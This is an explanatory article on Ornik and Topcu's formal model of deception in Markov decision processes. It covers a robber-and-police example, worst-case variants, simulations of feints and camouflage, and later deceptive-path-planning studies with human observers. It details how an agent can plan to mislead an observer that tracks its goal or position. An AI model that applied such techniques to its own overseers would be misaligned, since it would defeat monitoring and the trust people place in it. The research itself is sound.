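# Ornik and Topcu's formal model of deception in optimal control

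## An agent with a goal to hide

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system to best meet an objective over time. Engineers use it for aircraft, power stations and robots. In its usual form, the party doing the steering, called the agent, is limited only by physics and chance, and nobody is watching it. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) added a second party that watches the agent, tries to work out its objective, and will spoil the plan if it succeeds. They call this party the adversary, but "observer" is a plainer name, since in the model it only watches and learns. The agent therefore has a reason to mislead the observer while still pursuing its objective, and Ornik and Topcu wanted a definition of misleading that was exact enough to compute with.

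Melkior Ornik and Ufuk Topcu posted the work on the preprint server arXiv in May 2018, when both were at the University of Texas at Austin. An eight-page version appeared later that year in the proceedings of the 56th Annual Allerton Conference on Communication, Control, and Computing. LEADCAT, Ornik's research group at the University of Illinois, lists the preprint as the extended version of that paper. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Air Force Research Laboratory and Army Research Office funded the work.

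### The robbers and the police

Most of the paper uses the example of a gang of robbers that has picked a bank to rob. The police know which banks the gang might be after and can follow the robbers' every turn, but they don't know which bank is the target. If they work it out in time, the robbers suffer a loss when they arrive instead of getting the money. Ornik and Topcu describe this as a version of "heaven and hell", a well-known test problem in planning under uncertainty. In their version, there is no hell at the start, but heaven turns into hell once the observer has located it.

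Ornik and Topcu model the story as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, $S$, where a state is everything about the agent's present situation that affects what can happen next. For the robbers, it is the tile of a square grid on which they stand. The MDP also has a set of actions, $A$. The robbers can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay where they are. The last part is a rule, $P(s, a, s')$, which gives the probability that an agent in state $s$ who takes action $a$ ends up in state $s'$. For each pair of state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. Every move on the robbers' grid succeeds, but the general model also allows for a car that stalls one time in ten, with probability 0.9 of reaching the next tile and 0.1 of staying on the present one. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend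 only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

An MDP describes what the agent can do. What the agent wants comes in through a reward, $R(s, a)$, a number that it collects at each time step for being in state $s$ and taking action $a$. Ornik and Topcu call this the nominal reward, meaning what the agent would earn if nobody were watching. The robbers get 10 for every time step they spend at their chosen bank and 0 anywhere else. (So the robbery is less like a single grab than like a tap that runs for as long as they stand next to it, which matters later.) A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that settles which action the agent takes in each situation. The nominal optimal policy is the one with the largest expected total reward:

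$$\pi_N^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, \pi_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy's action at that time, and $T$ is the last time step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and "argmax" means the policy with the highest average.

Textbooks have known how to solve this problem since the 1950s, and the usual way is to work backwards. At the last time step, being at the bank is worth 10 and being anywhere else is worth nothing. One step earlier, the bank is worth 20, because the robbers can stay, and each tile next to it is worth 10, because they can step in. In general the value of a state at time $t$ is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state:

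$$V_t(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Each step of the calculation assigns values to the next ring of tiles around the bank, until every tile has a value. The best policy is then to keep moving to the neighboring tile with the highest value.

If the banks paid more at night, $R$ would depend on the time as well as the tile, but the method would still work if the state included the time. Ornik and Topcu mention this only in a remark, but they treat deception the same way, by including the observer's belief in the state. The backward calculation then works as before.

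### Why the shortest route gives the bank away

When the robbers have no police to worry about, their best strategy is to take the shortest path to their bank and stay there until time runs out.

Suppose the bank lies four blocks east and two blocks north of where the robbers start, and a second bank, which they have no interest in, lies four blocks west and two blocks north. Every shortest route to the eastern bank takes six steps, four east and two north, in one of fifteen possible orders. If the run lasts from time 0 to time 20, the robbers arrive at time 6, spend fifteen time steps at the bank and collect 150. All fifteen routes earn that amount, and any longer route earns less. A feint of one block west and back, to draw police attention to the other bank, takes two time steps and reduces the total by 20.

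A step north brings the robbers closer to both banks, so the police learn nothing from it. A step east brings them closer to one bank and farther from the other, which suggests their target. Robbers who drive their two northward blocks first can keep the police guessing for two steps, but the nominal reward is the same for any order, so it gives them no reason to choose this one. From the third step on, they move only east until they reach the bank. They then stay there, which reveals more than any turn they took on the way.

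An efficient route helps reveal the robbers' target, because a watcher who assumes that they waste no time can rule out every bank for which their route so far would have been wasteful. The more efficient the robbers are, the safer that assumption becomes. The police in Ornik and Topcu's simulation follow a crude rule in which they occasionally switch their suspicion to a bank that the robbers have just moved closer to or are standing at. Against robbers who follow the nominal policy, even this rule eventually leads the police to the right bank with probability 1, and from then on the robbers lose reward at every step. The nominal policy is the best one when nobody is watching, but against these police it is the worst one the robbers could have over a long run.

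Ornik and Topcu assume that both sides know the map, the available moves and the transition probabilities. The police always see where the robbers are and what they do. They also know what form the reward takes, and the only thing they don't know is which of the candidate banks carries it. The robbers can mislead them only by the way they drive. Whether the feint to the west is worth its 20 depends on how much the robbers gain from having the police suspect the wrong bank, and $R$ doesn't measure that gain. Ornik and Topcu therefore add a second reward, the belief-induced reward, which varies with what the observer currently believes.

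### Deception before 2018

Ornik and Topcu cite many earlier formal or semi-formal treatments of deception, covering computer network security, attacks on networked control systems, pursuit and evasion, robots modelled on squirrels, surprise in war, and deception between people in close relationships. They object that each field defines deception to fit its own application, so little carries over from one to the next. Bringing these cases under one structure, they write, would be "a significant breakthrough". Other work was general enough but did not account for behaviour that unfolds over time.

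Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, studied a game of that second sort. An attacker must strike one of two targets, and a defender has three units to divide between them. In the basic version, neither side knows what the other has chosen. The attacker's best strategy is to choose a target by tossing a coin. The defender puts all three units at one target or splits them two and one, depending on how much protection one or two units give, and picks at random which target gets the larger share. Hespanha and colleagues then let the defender reveal units to the attacker. For instance, the defender could show the lone unit at the weakly held target to make it look well guarded. If the attacker sees only what the defender chooses to show, this doesn't change the expected outcome, because the attacker can ignore the display and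 keep tossing the coin. Deception can help the defender who only partly controls what the attacker sees, because the attacker's sensors then sometimes detect hidden units, and the defender can gain by making that evidence less reliable.

That result counts against the idea that more control over the evidence always helps the deceiver. But each side moves only once, so the game leaves out three things that are central to the robbers' problem: a route to watch, a belief that builds up turn by turn, and the chance to mislead now and benefit later.

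Earlier research also covered games that run over time. Ornik and Topcu cite Rajdeep Singh's 2006 doctoral thesis on deception in two-player stochastic games, where chance and both players' moves together decide the next state. A year later, McEneaney and Singh's *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making* gave a compact example from the same line of work. A Red player has four ground units and tries to get at least one to a Blue asset before time runs out. Blue has two unmanned aircraft, which need at least two time steps to switch from one road to the other. Red knows the true state of the game, but Blue has to rely on sensors, which Red can fool with decoys on one road and stealth on the other.

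McEneaney and Singh study the problem from the position of the deceived player, Blue. If Blue acts on the most likely reading of the sensors, Red can exploit it. Blue does better by also weighing how bad each possible situation would be, and best by solving the game with Red's deception included. This last approach is harder to compute because Blue has to keep track of a function over all the probability distributions it might hold. That function is infinite-dimensional in general, and McEneaney and Singh reduce it to a finite one only under certain conditions.

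In *A Theory of Deception*, the economists Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) also model two players who both act. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player does the best they can given what they understand of the other. Their earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), defines deception as choosing actions "to induce erroneous inferences so as to take advantage of them", which is very close in spirit to what the robbers do. It is hard to explain why the other player is deceived, because a fully rational player in equilibrium understands the opponent's strategy correctly and so, Ettinger and Jehiel argue, cannot be deceived in their sense.

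They resolve this by giving the victim a coarse view of the world. One of their examples is the belief that honest people look you in the eye. Suppose half of all people are honest and always make eye contact, while the other half are manipulative, find it slightly unpleasant, and do it only when something is at stake, which is one encounter in ten. Someone who knows only the overall averages will judge a person who makes eye contact to be honest with probability $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5)$, or about 91 percent. When something is at stake, the correct figure is 50 percent, because everybody makes eye contact in those encounters. The victim's general knowledge is accurate, but a manipulator can exploit the victim's mistake of applying it to encounters where something is at stake.

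Ornik and Topcu group Singh's thesis with Ettinger and Jehiel's theory as models of two symmetric players in equilibrium. "Symmetric" is a fair description of the players' roles, since both choose actions and have something to gain, but it fits their abilities less well. In Singh's thesis, Red sees things that Blue cannot, and in Ettinger and Jehiel's theory, the person who trusts eye contact reasons worse than the person who exploits that trust.

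In Ornik and Topcu's own model, only one agent acts, while an observer watches and learns but has no moves. The police cannot close a street or slow the robbers' car, and the transition rule $P$ stays the same whatever they believe. The police's beliefs matter only because they change the robbers' reward. Deception is therefore a problem for a single decision-maker, with no equilibrium to find, and in the simplest case the backward calculation solves it directly.

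Ornik and Topcu's model does not let the observer adapt to deception. The police follow a fixed rule for changing their minds, and they cannot abandon the rule if the robbers find a trick that works against it. In Hespanha and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker can decide that the evidence is worthless and ignore it.

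## The definition and what it assumes about the observer

Ornik and Topcu extend an ordinary MDP with a set of beliefs that the observer can hold and a reward that depends on which belief it holds. They call the set the belief space, $\mathcal{B}$, and write $B_t$ for the observer's belief at time $t$. A belief concerns the agent's intentions, and they use "intention" loosely for any property of the agent that matters to the observer, such as the agent's goal, its next action or the reward it has collected so far. Formally, $\mathcal{B}$ can be any set.

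In the robbery example, the simplest choice for the belief set $\mathcal{B}$ is the list of candidate banks, so that the police always suspect exactly one of them. If $\mathcal{B}$ were instead the set of probability distributions over the banks, the police could be 70 percent sure of the eastern one. In the paper's other example, an agent uses camouflage against an observer that knows the agent's goal and is trying to track its position, so each belief is a tile of the grid.

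The belief-induced reward, $L(s, B, a, t)$, is what the agent collects at time $t$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ while the observer holds belief $B$. For the robbers it has three cases:

$$L(s,B,a,t) = \begin{cases} L^+ > 0 & \text{at the chosen bank, while the police suspect another} \\ L^- < 0 & \text{at the chosen bank, while the police suspect it} \\ 0 & \text{anywhere else} \end{cases}$$

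The natural way to construct $L$ is to modify the nominal reward $R$. One form Ornik and Topcu suggest is $R(s,a,t) + H(B)$, where $H$ depends only on the belief. The robbers' reward doesn't fit that form, because suspicion doesn't lower it until they are at the bank, whereas $H(B)$ would apply wherever they were. The general theory assumes no connection between $L$ and $R$, which matters a good deal for what counts as deception.

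With $L$ in place of $R$, the agent's problem looks almost the same as before. Leaving out the dependence on time, as the paper does for MDPs, the best policy is

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t, B_t, \pi_t)\right]$$

The model also requires a rule for how $B_t$ changes, called the belief dynamics, $f$. In the simplest case, $f(s, B, a, B')$ is the probability that an observer who holds belief $B$ and sees the agent take action $a$ in state $s$ will hold belief $B'$ at the next step.

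### Treating the belief as part of the state

Every move the robbers make can change both their own position and the police's belief. Ornik and Topcu therefore treat the pair $(s, B)$ as a single, larger state. The set of all such pairs is the product state space, $S \times \mathcal{B}$. The first half of the pair moves according to $P$ and the second half according to $f$. This is again an MDP, and the backward calculation becomes

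$$V_t(s,B) = \max_a\Big[L(s,B,a) + \sum_{s'}\sum_{B'} P(s,a,s')\,f(s,B,a,B')\,V_{t+1}(s',B')\Big]$$

Suppose the robbers are one tile from their target bank with one move left. Ending at the bank is worth 10 if the police suspect the other bank and $-10$ if they suspect the right one. Police who see the robbers step in switch their suspicion to that bank with probability 0.1. If the police currently suspect the other bank, stepping in has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$, so the robbers should go. If the police already suspect the right bank, stepping in is worth $-10$ and staying put is worth 0, so the robbers should stay. The best action on the same tile therefore depends on what the police think. With more time left, the calculation also includes the value of changing the police's minds first, which is why the robbers may feint.

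Ornik and Topcu call this Problem 7, "optimal deception". Standard methods solve it if the belief space is finite and the observer is memoryless, meaning that its next belief depends only on its current belief and on the agent's current state and action. The best policy then depends only on the agent's state, the observer's belief and the time.

The memory condition is the less restrictive of the two, because anything the observer remembers can be included in $\mathcal{B}$. However, this can make $\mathcal{B}$ very large. With five possible moves at each step, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences over twenty steps, and an observer that remembered everything would need at least one belief for each.

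The assumption that the observer has finitely many possible beliefs is harder to satisfy. Ornik and Topcu's example of a memoryless learner is online inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts an estimate of the agent's reward function after every action it sees. That estimate is a list of real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs and the finite method no longer applies. The same is true of an observer that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) analyses a closely related model with such an observer and proves that deciding whether any policy can reach a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The reduction to a standard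 MDP therefore always helps to state the problem, but makes it easy to solve only when the observer has fairly few possible beliefs.

### What counts as deception

Ornik and Topcu define deception as any "exploitation of prior or side information that the agent may have" about $L$ and the dynamics of $\mathcal{B}$ to design a better policy. The policy that solves Problem 7 makes the fullest use of that information, so they call it the optimal deceptive policy. In the running example, the robbers deceive if they in some way exploit their knowledge that the police are trying to learn their target, instead of simply taking the most direct route.

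On this wording, whether an agent is deceptive depends on how it arrives at its policy. Two gangs might both drive their northward blocks first, one out of habit and the other because it has worked out how the police will react. Only the second gang is deceiving anyone, although the police see the same drive from both.

The name "optimal deceptive policy" also covers cases with no deception in the everyday sense. If $L$ does not depend on the observer's belief, the optimal deceptive policy is the same as the nominal one. The robbers then take the shortest route, and what they know about the police does not help them find a better one.

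### What the observer cannot do

The problem stays this simple only because the observer is so limited:

- The observer has no goal and takes no actions. Whatever the police would do with a correct suspicion is already part of $L$.
- The observer learns by a fixed rule, $f$, which does not change during the run.
- The observer does not suspect deception, unless $f$ happens to describe a suspicious observer.
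- In the basic case, the agent knows $f$ and $L$ exactly and sees the observer's belief at every step.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that assumptions of this kind can reduce a general model, in which two agents reason about each other, to a single agent's planning problem. The reduction requires five conditions, including that the observer is passive and that the agent knows how the observer thinks. Without such conditions, the agent would have to predict how the observer will respond, which may depend on what the observer expects the agent to do.

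They also warn about the assumption that the observer is unsuspecting. Most models of how people infer goals from behaviour assume that the person being watched is unaware of it. Suppose an agent has two possible goals, X and Y, and heads for Y as a feint. An observer who knows that the agent is trying to mislead it might correctly conclude that the real goal is X.

Ornik and Topcu's framework can accommodate such an observer, since $f$ could be a rule by which the police distrust the first bank the robbers approach. But the robbers would also know this rule, and could approach their real target first. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with an observer that retrains after each run, and no longer lets the agent see the observer's belief while acting.

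Since belief acts only through $L$, the definition also doesn't carry over easily to agents that have no reward, only a requirement to meet, such as "reach the eastern bank and never enter the park". A known construction turns such a requirement into a reward whose expected total is the probability of meeting it. But that probability comes from the transition rule $P$, so making it depend on the observer's belief would in effect let the observer change how the agent moves. Ornik and Topcu conclude that these goals need a separate definition, but they allow such requirements as limits on an agent that also has a reward, for example robbers who must never enter one of the false banks.

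### When the agent knows less

The assumption that the agent knows everything about the observer is often unrealistic, because an adversary has good reason to hide what it thinks. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, point out that solving for the best belief-induced policy gives the true optimum only if the agent's model of the observer is correct, which they think unlikely. Ornik and Topcu consider three gaps in the agent's knowledge: what the observer currently believes, how its beliefs change, and how they affect the reward.

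If the agent cannot see the observer's belief (Problem 9), it still knows its own position. Problems in which one part of the state is visible and another hidden go by the name of mixed-observability MDPs. As *Learning to Trust* (2025) explains, the planner then needs to keep probabilities only for the hidden part, which can save a great deal of computation. Here the hidden part is the observer's belief, so the agent keeps a probability distribution over what the observer might be thinking. Write $q_t(B)$ for the probability that the observer holds belief $B$ at time $t$, and $a_t$ for the action that the policy chooses. The agent's expected reward at that step is then

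$$\bar{L}_t = \sum_{B} L(s_t,B,a_t)\,q_t(B)$$

The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total of these rewards, while the probabilities change by the rule

$$q_{t+1}(B') = \sum_{B} f(s_t,B,a_t,B')\,q_t(B)$$

In the preprint's version of this rule, equation (8), both sides have the time index $t$. The index on the left must be a misprint for $t+1$, since the rule describes how the probabilities at one step lead to those at the next.

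Suppose there are two banks and the robbers don't know which one the police suspect, so each has probability 0.5. The robbers step east, toward their target, and if the police suspected the western bank, they switch to the eastern one with probability 0.1. The probability that the police suspect the eastern bank rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. If the robbers were standing at the eastern bank, their expected reward for the step would be $0.45 \times 10 - 0.55 \times 10 = -1$.

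The robbers can work out these numbers before they set off because they learn nothing more on the way about what the police think, provided they ignore their own takings. Robbers who lose 10 on reaching the bank know at once that the police have identified it. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge this in a remark but leave it out of the model. Including it would give the robbers another reason to visit the bank, since they could find out what the police believe.

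The solution also depends on the initial guess, $q_0$, and a bad guess can lead to a poor policy. If the agent knows the observer's starting belief and $f$ is deterministic, the agent can track the observer's belief exactly without seeing it, and Problem 9 has the same solution as Problem 7.

When the agent doesn't know $f$ but does know a set $\mathcal{F}$ of rules that contains it (Problem 10), Ornik and Topcu have it prepare for the worst:

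$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\ \inf_{f_0,\ldots,f_{T-1}\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t,B_t,\pi_t)\right]$$

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is roughly the lowest value that any sequence of rules from the set could produce. In the earlier example of the robbers with one move left, stepping in was worth 8 when the police switched with probability 0.1. If the robbers knew only that the probability was between 0.1 and 0.6, they would have to plan for 0.6. Stepping in would then be worth $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$, and they would stay away, even if 0.1 were by far the most likely figure.

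The formula lets the rule change between steps. Ornik and Topcu prefer this to a rule that is unknown but constant, partly because it is usually easier to compute. Letting the rule change also covers some observers with a memory. For example, the police might become more likely to switch each time they are deceived, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the probability stayed within the range the robbers had planned for.

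The difficulty of the calculation depends on the shape of $\mathcal{F}$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that efficient methods rely on "rectangular" sets, in which the worst case can be chosen independently for each state or for each state-action pair. An earlier survey with the same title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), reports a result by Iyengar that for sets rectangular in state-action pairs, the guaranteed reward is the same whether the unknown rule is constant or changing. A single unknown switching probability does not give a rectangular set, because the same probability has to apply everywhere. The robbers could still use the efficient method by treating the probability as if it varied from tile to tile, but they would then be planning against a more dangerous observer than the one they face.

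The remaining uncertainty is about the reward itself (Problem 11). The agent knows only a set of values, $\mathcal{L}(s,B,a)$, that it might collect for each combination of state, belief and action. Ornik and Topcu show (Proposition 12) that the agent can replace each set by its greatest lower bound and solve Problem 7 as before. If the take at an unsuspected bank could be anything from 2 to 10, the robbers should plan as if it were 2. They call the proof obvious, and it is, because the formula in Problem 11 already has the lower bound inside the sum. This is a sensible way to pose the problem because a low reward at one step doesn't change the state or the belief at the next, so the worst reward is the same whatever the agent plans to do later. If the reward were unknown but constant, the usual approach would be to minimize the agent's greatest possible regret, which is generally too hard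 to compute.

In all three problems, the agent learns nothing about the observer during the run. Ornik and Topcu suggest as future work an agent that first learns how its adversary thinks and then uses that knowledge to deceive it.

### Honest agents that fit the definition

The definition doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The belief space is just a set, and $L$ can assign any number to any member of it. The definition also doesn't require the agent to intend to mislead anyone. Ornik and Topcu write that the agent may act "with the purposeful desire to modify the adversary's belief", but the formula contains only a total reward to maximize, and a change in the observer's belief matters only through its effect on that total.

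A case not discussed in the paper shows how broad this definition is. In it, a courier delivering cash to the eastern bank replaces the robbers, and guards who open the vault only for a van they are expecting replace the police. The courier gains 10 for each step at the bank if the guards expect the van there and loses 10 if they don't, which is the robbers' reward with the signs reversed. The van has a display that can show the name of either bank, and the guards believe what it shows. The courier knows all this and displays the eastern bank's name, so the guards are ready when the van arrives. By the paper's wording this is deception, because the courier has used information about $L$ and the belief dynamics to design a better policy, even though the courier told the truth and the guards believed it.

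Agents like the courier are a research subject in their own right. Miura and Zilberstein use belief-dependent rewards to produce "legible" behaviour, which makes the agent's intentions easy to read. One of their examples is a self-driving car that brakes early so that a pedestrian can tell it is going to stop. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, use a reward for legibility that is highest when the observer is certain of the agent's true goal and falls as the observer's belief moves away from that certainty. In a method with no explicit model of the observer, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent to maximize

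$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta I$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $I$ measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal. If $\beta$ is positive the agent signals its goal, and if $\beta$ is negative it hides it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and only the sign separates openness from concealment.

Ornik and Topcu could reply that they never meant to include the courier. They set out to model an adversary who would block the agent if it learned the agent's goal, and in the robbers' case $L$ is negative exactly when the police are right. The definition could easily require that a true belief never earn the agent more than a false one, and sometimes earn it less. Both of the paper's examples meet this condition, but the courier doesn't. However, the condition requires specifying which beliefs are true, and the paper deliberately leaves $\mathcal{B}$ abstract and $L$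 unrestricted to keep the theory general. The reply therefore works for the cases they had in mind, but not for the definition as written.

Even with the extra condition, the observer need not end up believing anything false. When $\mathcal{B}$ is a list of banks, police who don't suspect the right bank must suspect a wrong one. But when $\mathcal{B}$ consists of probabilities, the robbers can also benefit by keeping the police at fifty-fifty, which leaves them uncertain but not mistaken. Some definitions exclude this case. The 2025 survey *AI Deception*, for example, also sets intention aside but counts only behaviour that produces false beliefs.

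Later work that builds on the model puts a measure of deception into $L$. Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and a score for how deceptive the agent's behaviour has been, and note that the weight is hard to choose because the two quantities are on different scales. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, treat the two as separate objectives. They say that anyone using the model has to supply a model of the observer's beliefs, a function that scores each belief for deceptiveness, and $L$. With such a score, the courier's honest sign would no longer count as deception, but what counts as deception would then depend on whoever chose the score.

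## What the simulations and later experiments found

Ornik and Topcu tested their definition in two small simulations to see whether an agent that solves Problem 7 behaves in a way people would recognize as deceptive, and how much it gains over an agent that ignores the observer. In the main simulation, the robbers move on a grid with three candidate banks, and only bank 1 is their target. Each time step at bank 1 is worth 10 or −10, as in the earlier examples. The results are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 time steps each.

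### How the police change their minds

After every move by the robbers, the police keep their suspicion with probability $1-p$. The remaining probability, $p$, goes to the banks that the move points to, which are those the robbers have just come closer to and any bank where they are now standing. If the move points to several banks, they share $p$ equally. If it points to none, the police don't change their minds. When a move points to $n$ banks, the probability that the police will suspect bank $i$ at the next step is

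$$\Pr(B_{t+1}=i) = \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{if they already suspect } i} + \underbrace{p/n}_{\text{if the move points to } i}$$

where each term counts only if its condition holds.

In the simulation, $p$ is 0.1. Suppose the police suspect bank 2, and the robbers take a step that brings them closer to banks 1 and 3. The police keep suspecting bank 2 with probability 0.9 and switch to bank 1 or bank 3 with probability 0.05 each. If they had suspected bank 1 instead, they would keep suspecting it with probability $0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95$ and switch to bank 3 with probability 0.05.

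These police don't add up evidence. The tenth step toward bank 1 has no more effect on them than the first.

### Stay, leave, return

If the robbers drive straight to bank 1 and stay there, their average against these police approaches −10 per step as the run gets longer. Ornik and Topcu derive this limit from the rule, without simulation.

Robbers who follow the optimal deceptive policy earn an average reward of about 3.9 per step. In the run that Ornik and Topcu describe, they reach bank 1 after eight steps and stay, collecting 10 per step until the police realize which bank they are targeting. After a single loss of 10, they leave and head for another bank as if it were their target, which earns them nothing. Once the police suspect the wrong bank, the robbers return to bank 1 and repeat the cycle.

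A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The police have a 0.1 chance of switching to bank 1 when the robbers arrive and at each step the robbers stay, so an average visit brings nine good steps and one bad one, for a total of 80. After the robbers leave, the police take another ten steps on average to switch to a wrong bank. If the drive back takes almost no time, the robbers average 80 every twenty steps, or 4 per step. Slower police would help the robbers only slightly, because they would also take longer to fool. With $p = 0.05$, the same calculation gives 4.5.

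The direct policy is a weak baseline because it earns less than the 0 per step that the robbers would earn by staying at home. A stricter baseline is the 10 per step that they could earn at the bank if nobody were watching. Compared with that, even police who follow a very crude rule reduce the robbers' income by about 60 percent.

Ornik and Topcu also restricted where the robbers could go. Barring them from one of the two false banks made almost no difference, since they could pretend to target the other. Barring them from both reduced their takings considerably. This may be because, under the police's rule, robbers standing at a false bank give the police a new reason to suspect it at every step, while robbers who can only approach it must back away before approaching again.

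The robbers still did fairly well with incomplete knowledge. In one test they knew only that $p$ lay between 0.05 and 0.2, and in another only that the reward for an undetected step at the bank lay between 1 and 20. The true values were still 0.1 and 10. The robbers planned for the worst case and averaged a reward of around 3.5 in both tests. Ornik and Topcu attribute this to the simplicity of the reward, which gives the robbers little reason to do anything but stay, leave and return, whatever the exact numbers.

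Not knowing what the police currently believed hurt the robbers more. The exact policy for this case was too hard to compute, so the simulated robbers chose at random among the actions that would be best under each possible belief, giving more weight to beliefs that were more likely. They still did much better than robbers who took the direct route.

In the last test, the robbers planned for $p = 0.1$, but the police's true value was different. Errors of up to 0.1 made little difference beyond the random variation between runs, but larger errors could leave the robbers much worse off. Since a probability can't be negative, an error above 0.1 means the true $p$ is above 0.2, so the police learn more than twice as fast as the robbers expect. In all of these tests, the police's rule kept the same form, which the robbers knew.

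### Hiding a position instead of a goal

The second simulation is the camouflage example, in which the observer tries to track the agent's position. The agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid, which gives $25 \times 25 = 625$ combinations of position and belief. It can use camouflage on any move, for a penalty of 5. The observer sees the agent's position after a move without camouflage, but misses a camouflaged move with probability 0.9 and keeps its previous belief. The agent's reward is 10 at the goal, 5 one tile away and less farther out, but it gets no reward if the observer's guess is within one tile of its actual position.

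An agent that walks straight to the goal without camouflage is visible at every step and receives no reward. The optimal agent approaches the goal under camouflage and stays there camouflaged, with a net reward of 5 per step, until the observer spots it. It then walks away in full view so that the observer follows, and turns back under camouflage once it is far enough away. The observer's belief is perfectly accurate during the open walk, and the agent benefits later, when that belief is out of date.

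Ornik and Topcu conclude from the two simulations that their formal definition matches the common intuition about deception. The simulations show that the definition can produce behaviour that anyone would call deceptive, but they can't show that everything it covers is deception. The definition also covers the case of the honest courier, which most people would not call deception.

The simulations also provide little evidence about more capable observers. Ornik and Topcu concede that an observer with no memory and few possible beliefs can fall for a single trick "performed time and time again". Each cycle takes roughly twenty steps, so the police fall for the same feint about a hundred times in a 2,000-step run.

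### People as observers

Later researchers replaced this observer with more capable ones, including people. They tested their own planning methods instead of the robbers' policy, so their results are more relevant to the 2018 model's assumptions than to its simulations.

Liu and colleagues doubt that the agent's model of the observer will be correct, because the agent can't easily tell whether an observer is unsuspecting, alert to deception or somewhere in between. They propose two methods meant to work without such a model. With the ambiguity method, the agent prefers moves that would make sense for several goals at once. With the irrationality method, it gives up some progress for moves that make little sense for any goal. The ambiguity method still relies partly on an observer model, since it rates moves by the probabilities that a standard formula for recognizing goals would assign. Cao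 and colleagues later list it among methods that assume the agent knows how the observer thinks.

Liu and colleagues first tested both methods against a goal-recognition algorithm that did not account for deception, on path-planning maps and in the game Pac-Man. They scored each path by subtracting the true goal's probability from that of the most likely false goal and averaging the result over the path. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity method −0.16, and two settings of the irrationality method −0.13 and −0.009. Deception therefore reduced the true goal's lead, but on average the algorithm still rated the true goal as more likely than any false one. Deceptive agents also took longer, and some of the irrationality method's paths were more than four times as long as the direct ones.

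Liu and colleagues then showed partial paths to 69 people, after warning them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, participants guessed almost at random. Early on, they tended to favour a false goal even when the agent was honest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants suspected a feint. If so, suspicion made them worse at reading honest behaviour. But everyone received the same warning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of suspicion from the difficulty of judging which route is shortest.

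The deceptive paths still misled people three quarters of the way along, when the algorithm on average favoured the true goal. But with three candidate goals, the ambiguity method no longer had any advantage over honest driving at that stage. The participants earned four dollars for about twelve minutes' work and lost nothing by guessing wrong, so they are a weak substitute for a determined adversary.

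Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, changed the observer's rule itself. In place of police who jump from one suspect to another, they assume an observer who gives every goal a probability and expects the agent to travel fairly efficiently. If the agent started at $s_1$ and is now at $s_T$, the probability of goal $G$ is proportional to

$$\Pr(G)\; e^{\,V_G(s_T) - V_G(s_1)}$$

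Here $\Pr(G)$ is the probability the observer initially assigned to $G$, and $V_G(s)$ is roughly minus the cost of getting from $s$ to $G$. A goal becomes more probable as the remaining cost of reaching it falls. Suppose each step costs 1 and the observer considers two banks equally likely. One step toward the eastern bank and away from the western one raises the probability of the eastern bank from 50 to about 88 percent. In the 2018 simulation, police who suspected the western bank would switch to the eastern one after the same step with a probability of only 0.1.

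This formula also avoids the problem of infinitely many possible beliefs. Because the starting point is fixed, the observer's probabilities depend only on where the agent is now. The planner therefore doesn't have to include the belief in the state and can compute the best deceptive policy efficiently. The drawback is that the observer ignores the route, so it can't distinguish an agent that drove to a decoy and came back from one that never left.

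Savas and colleagues ran two online studies with this method, in which each person saw part of a single path and guessed the agent's goal. The first had 320 participants and used a 9 by 9 grid with two goals. The method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the direct route and twice as often as an earlier method that improves a path by small local changes. The simple rule of visiting a decoy first also did significantly better than the direct route and the local method.

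In the second study, with 240 participants and four goals, that rule chose a decoy on a direct route to the true goal. The agent following it therefore made no real feint, and the new method was significantly more deceptive. The new method did no better than the local one on participants' first guesses, but it did better when Savas and colleagues also counted second guesses.

They also simulated deliveries on Manhattan's road network, using real data on driving speeds. An agent that had to arrive within 40 minutes with a probability of at least 0.8 headed for a decoy first. When it had only 30 minutes, it took the shortest route.

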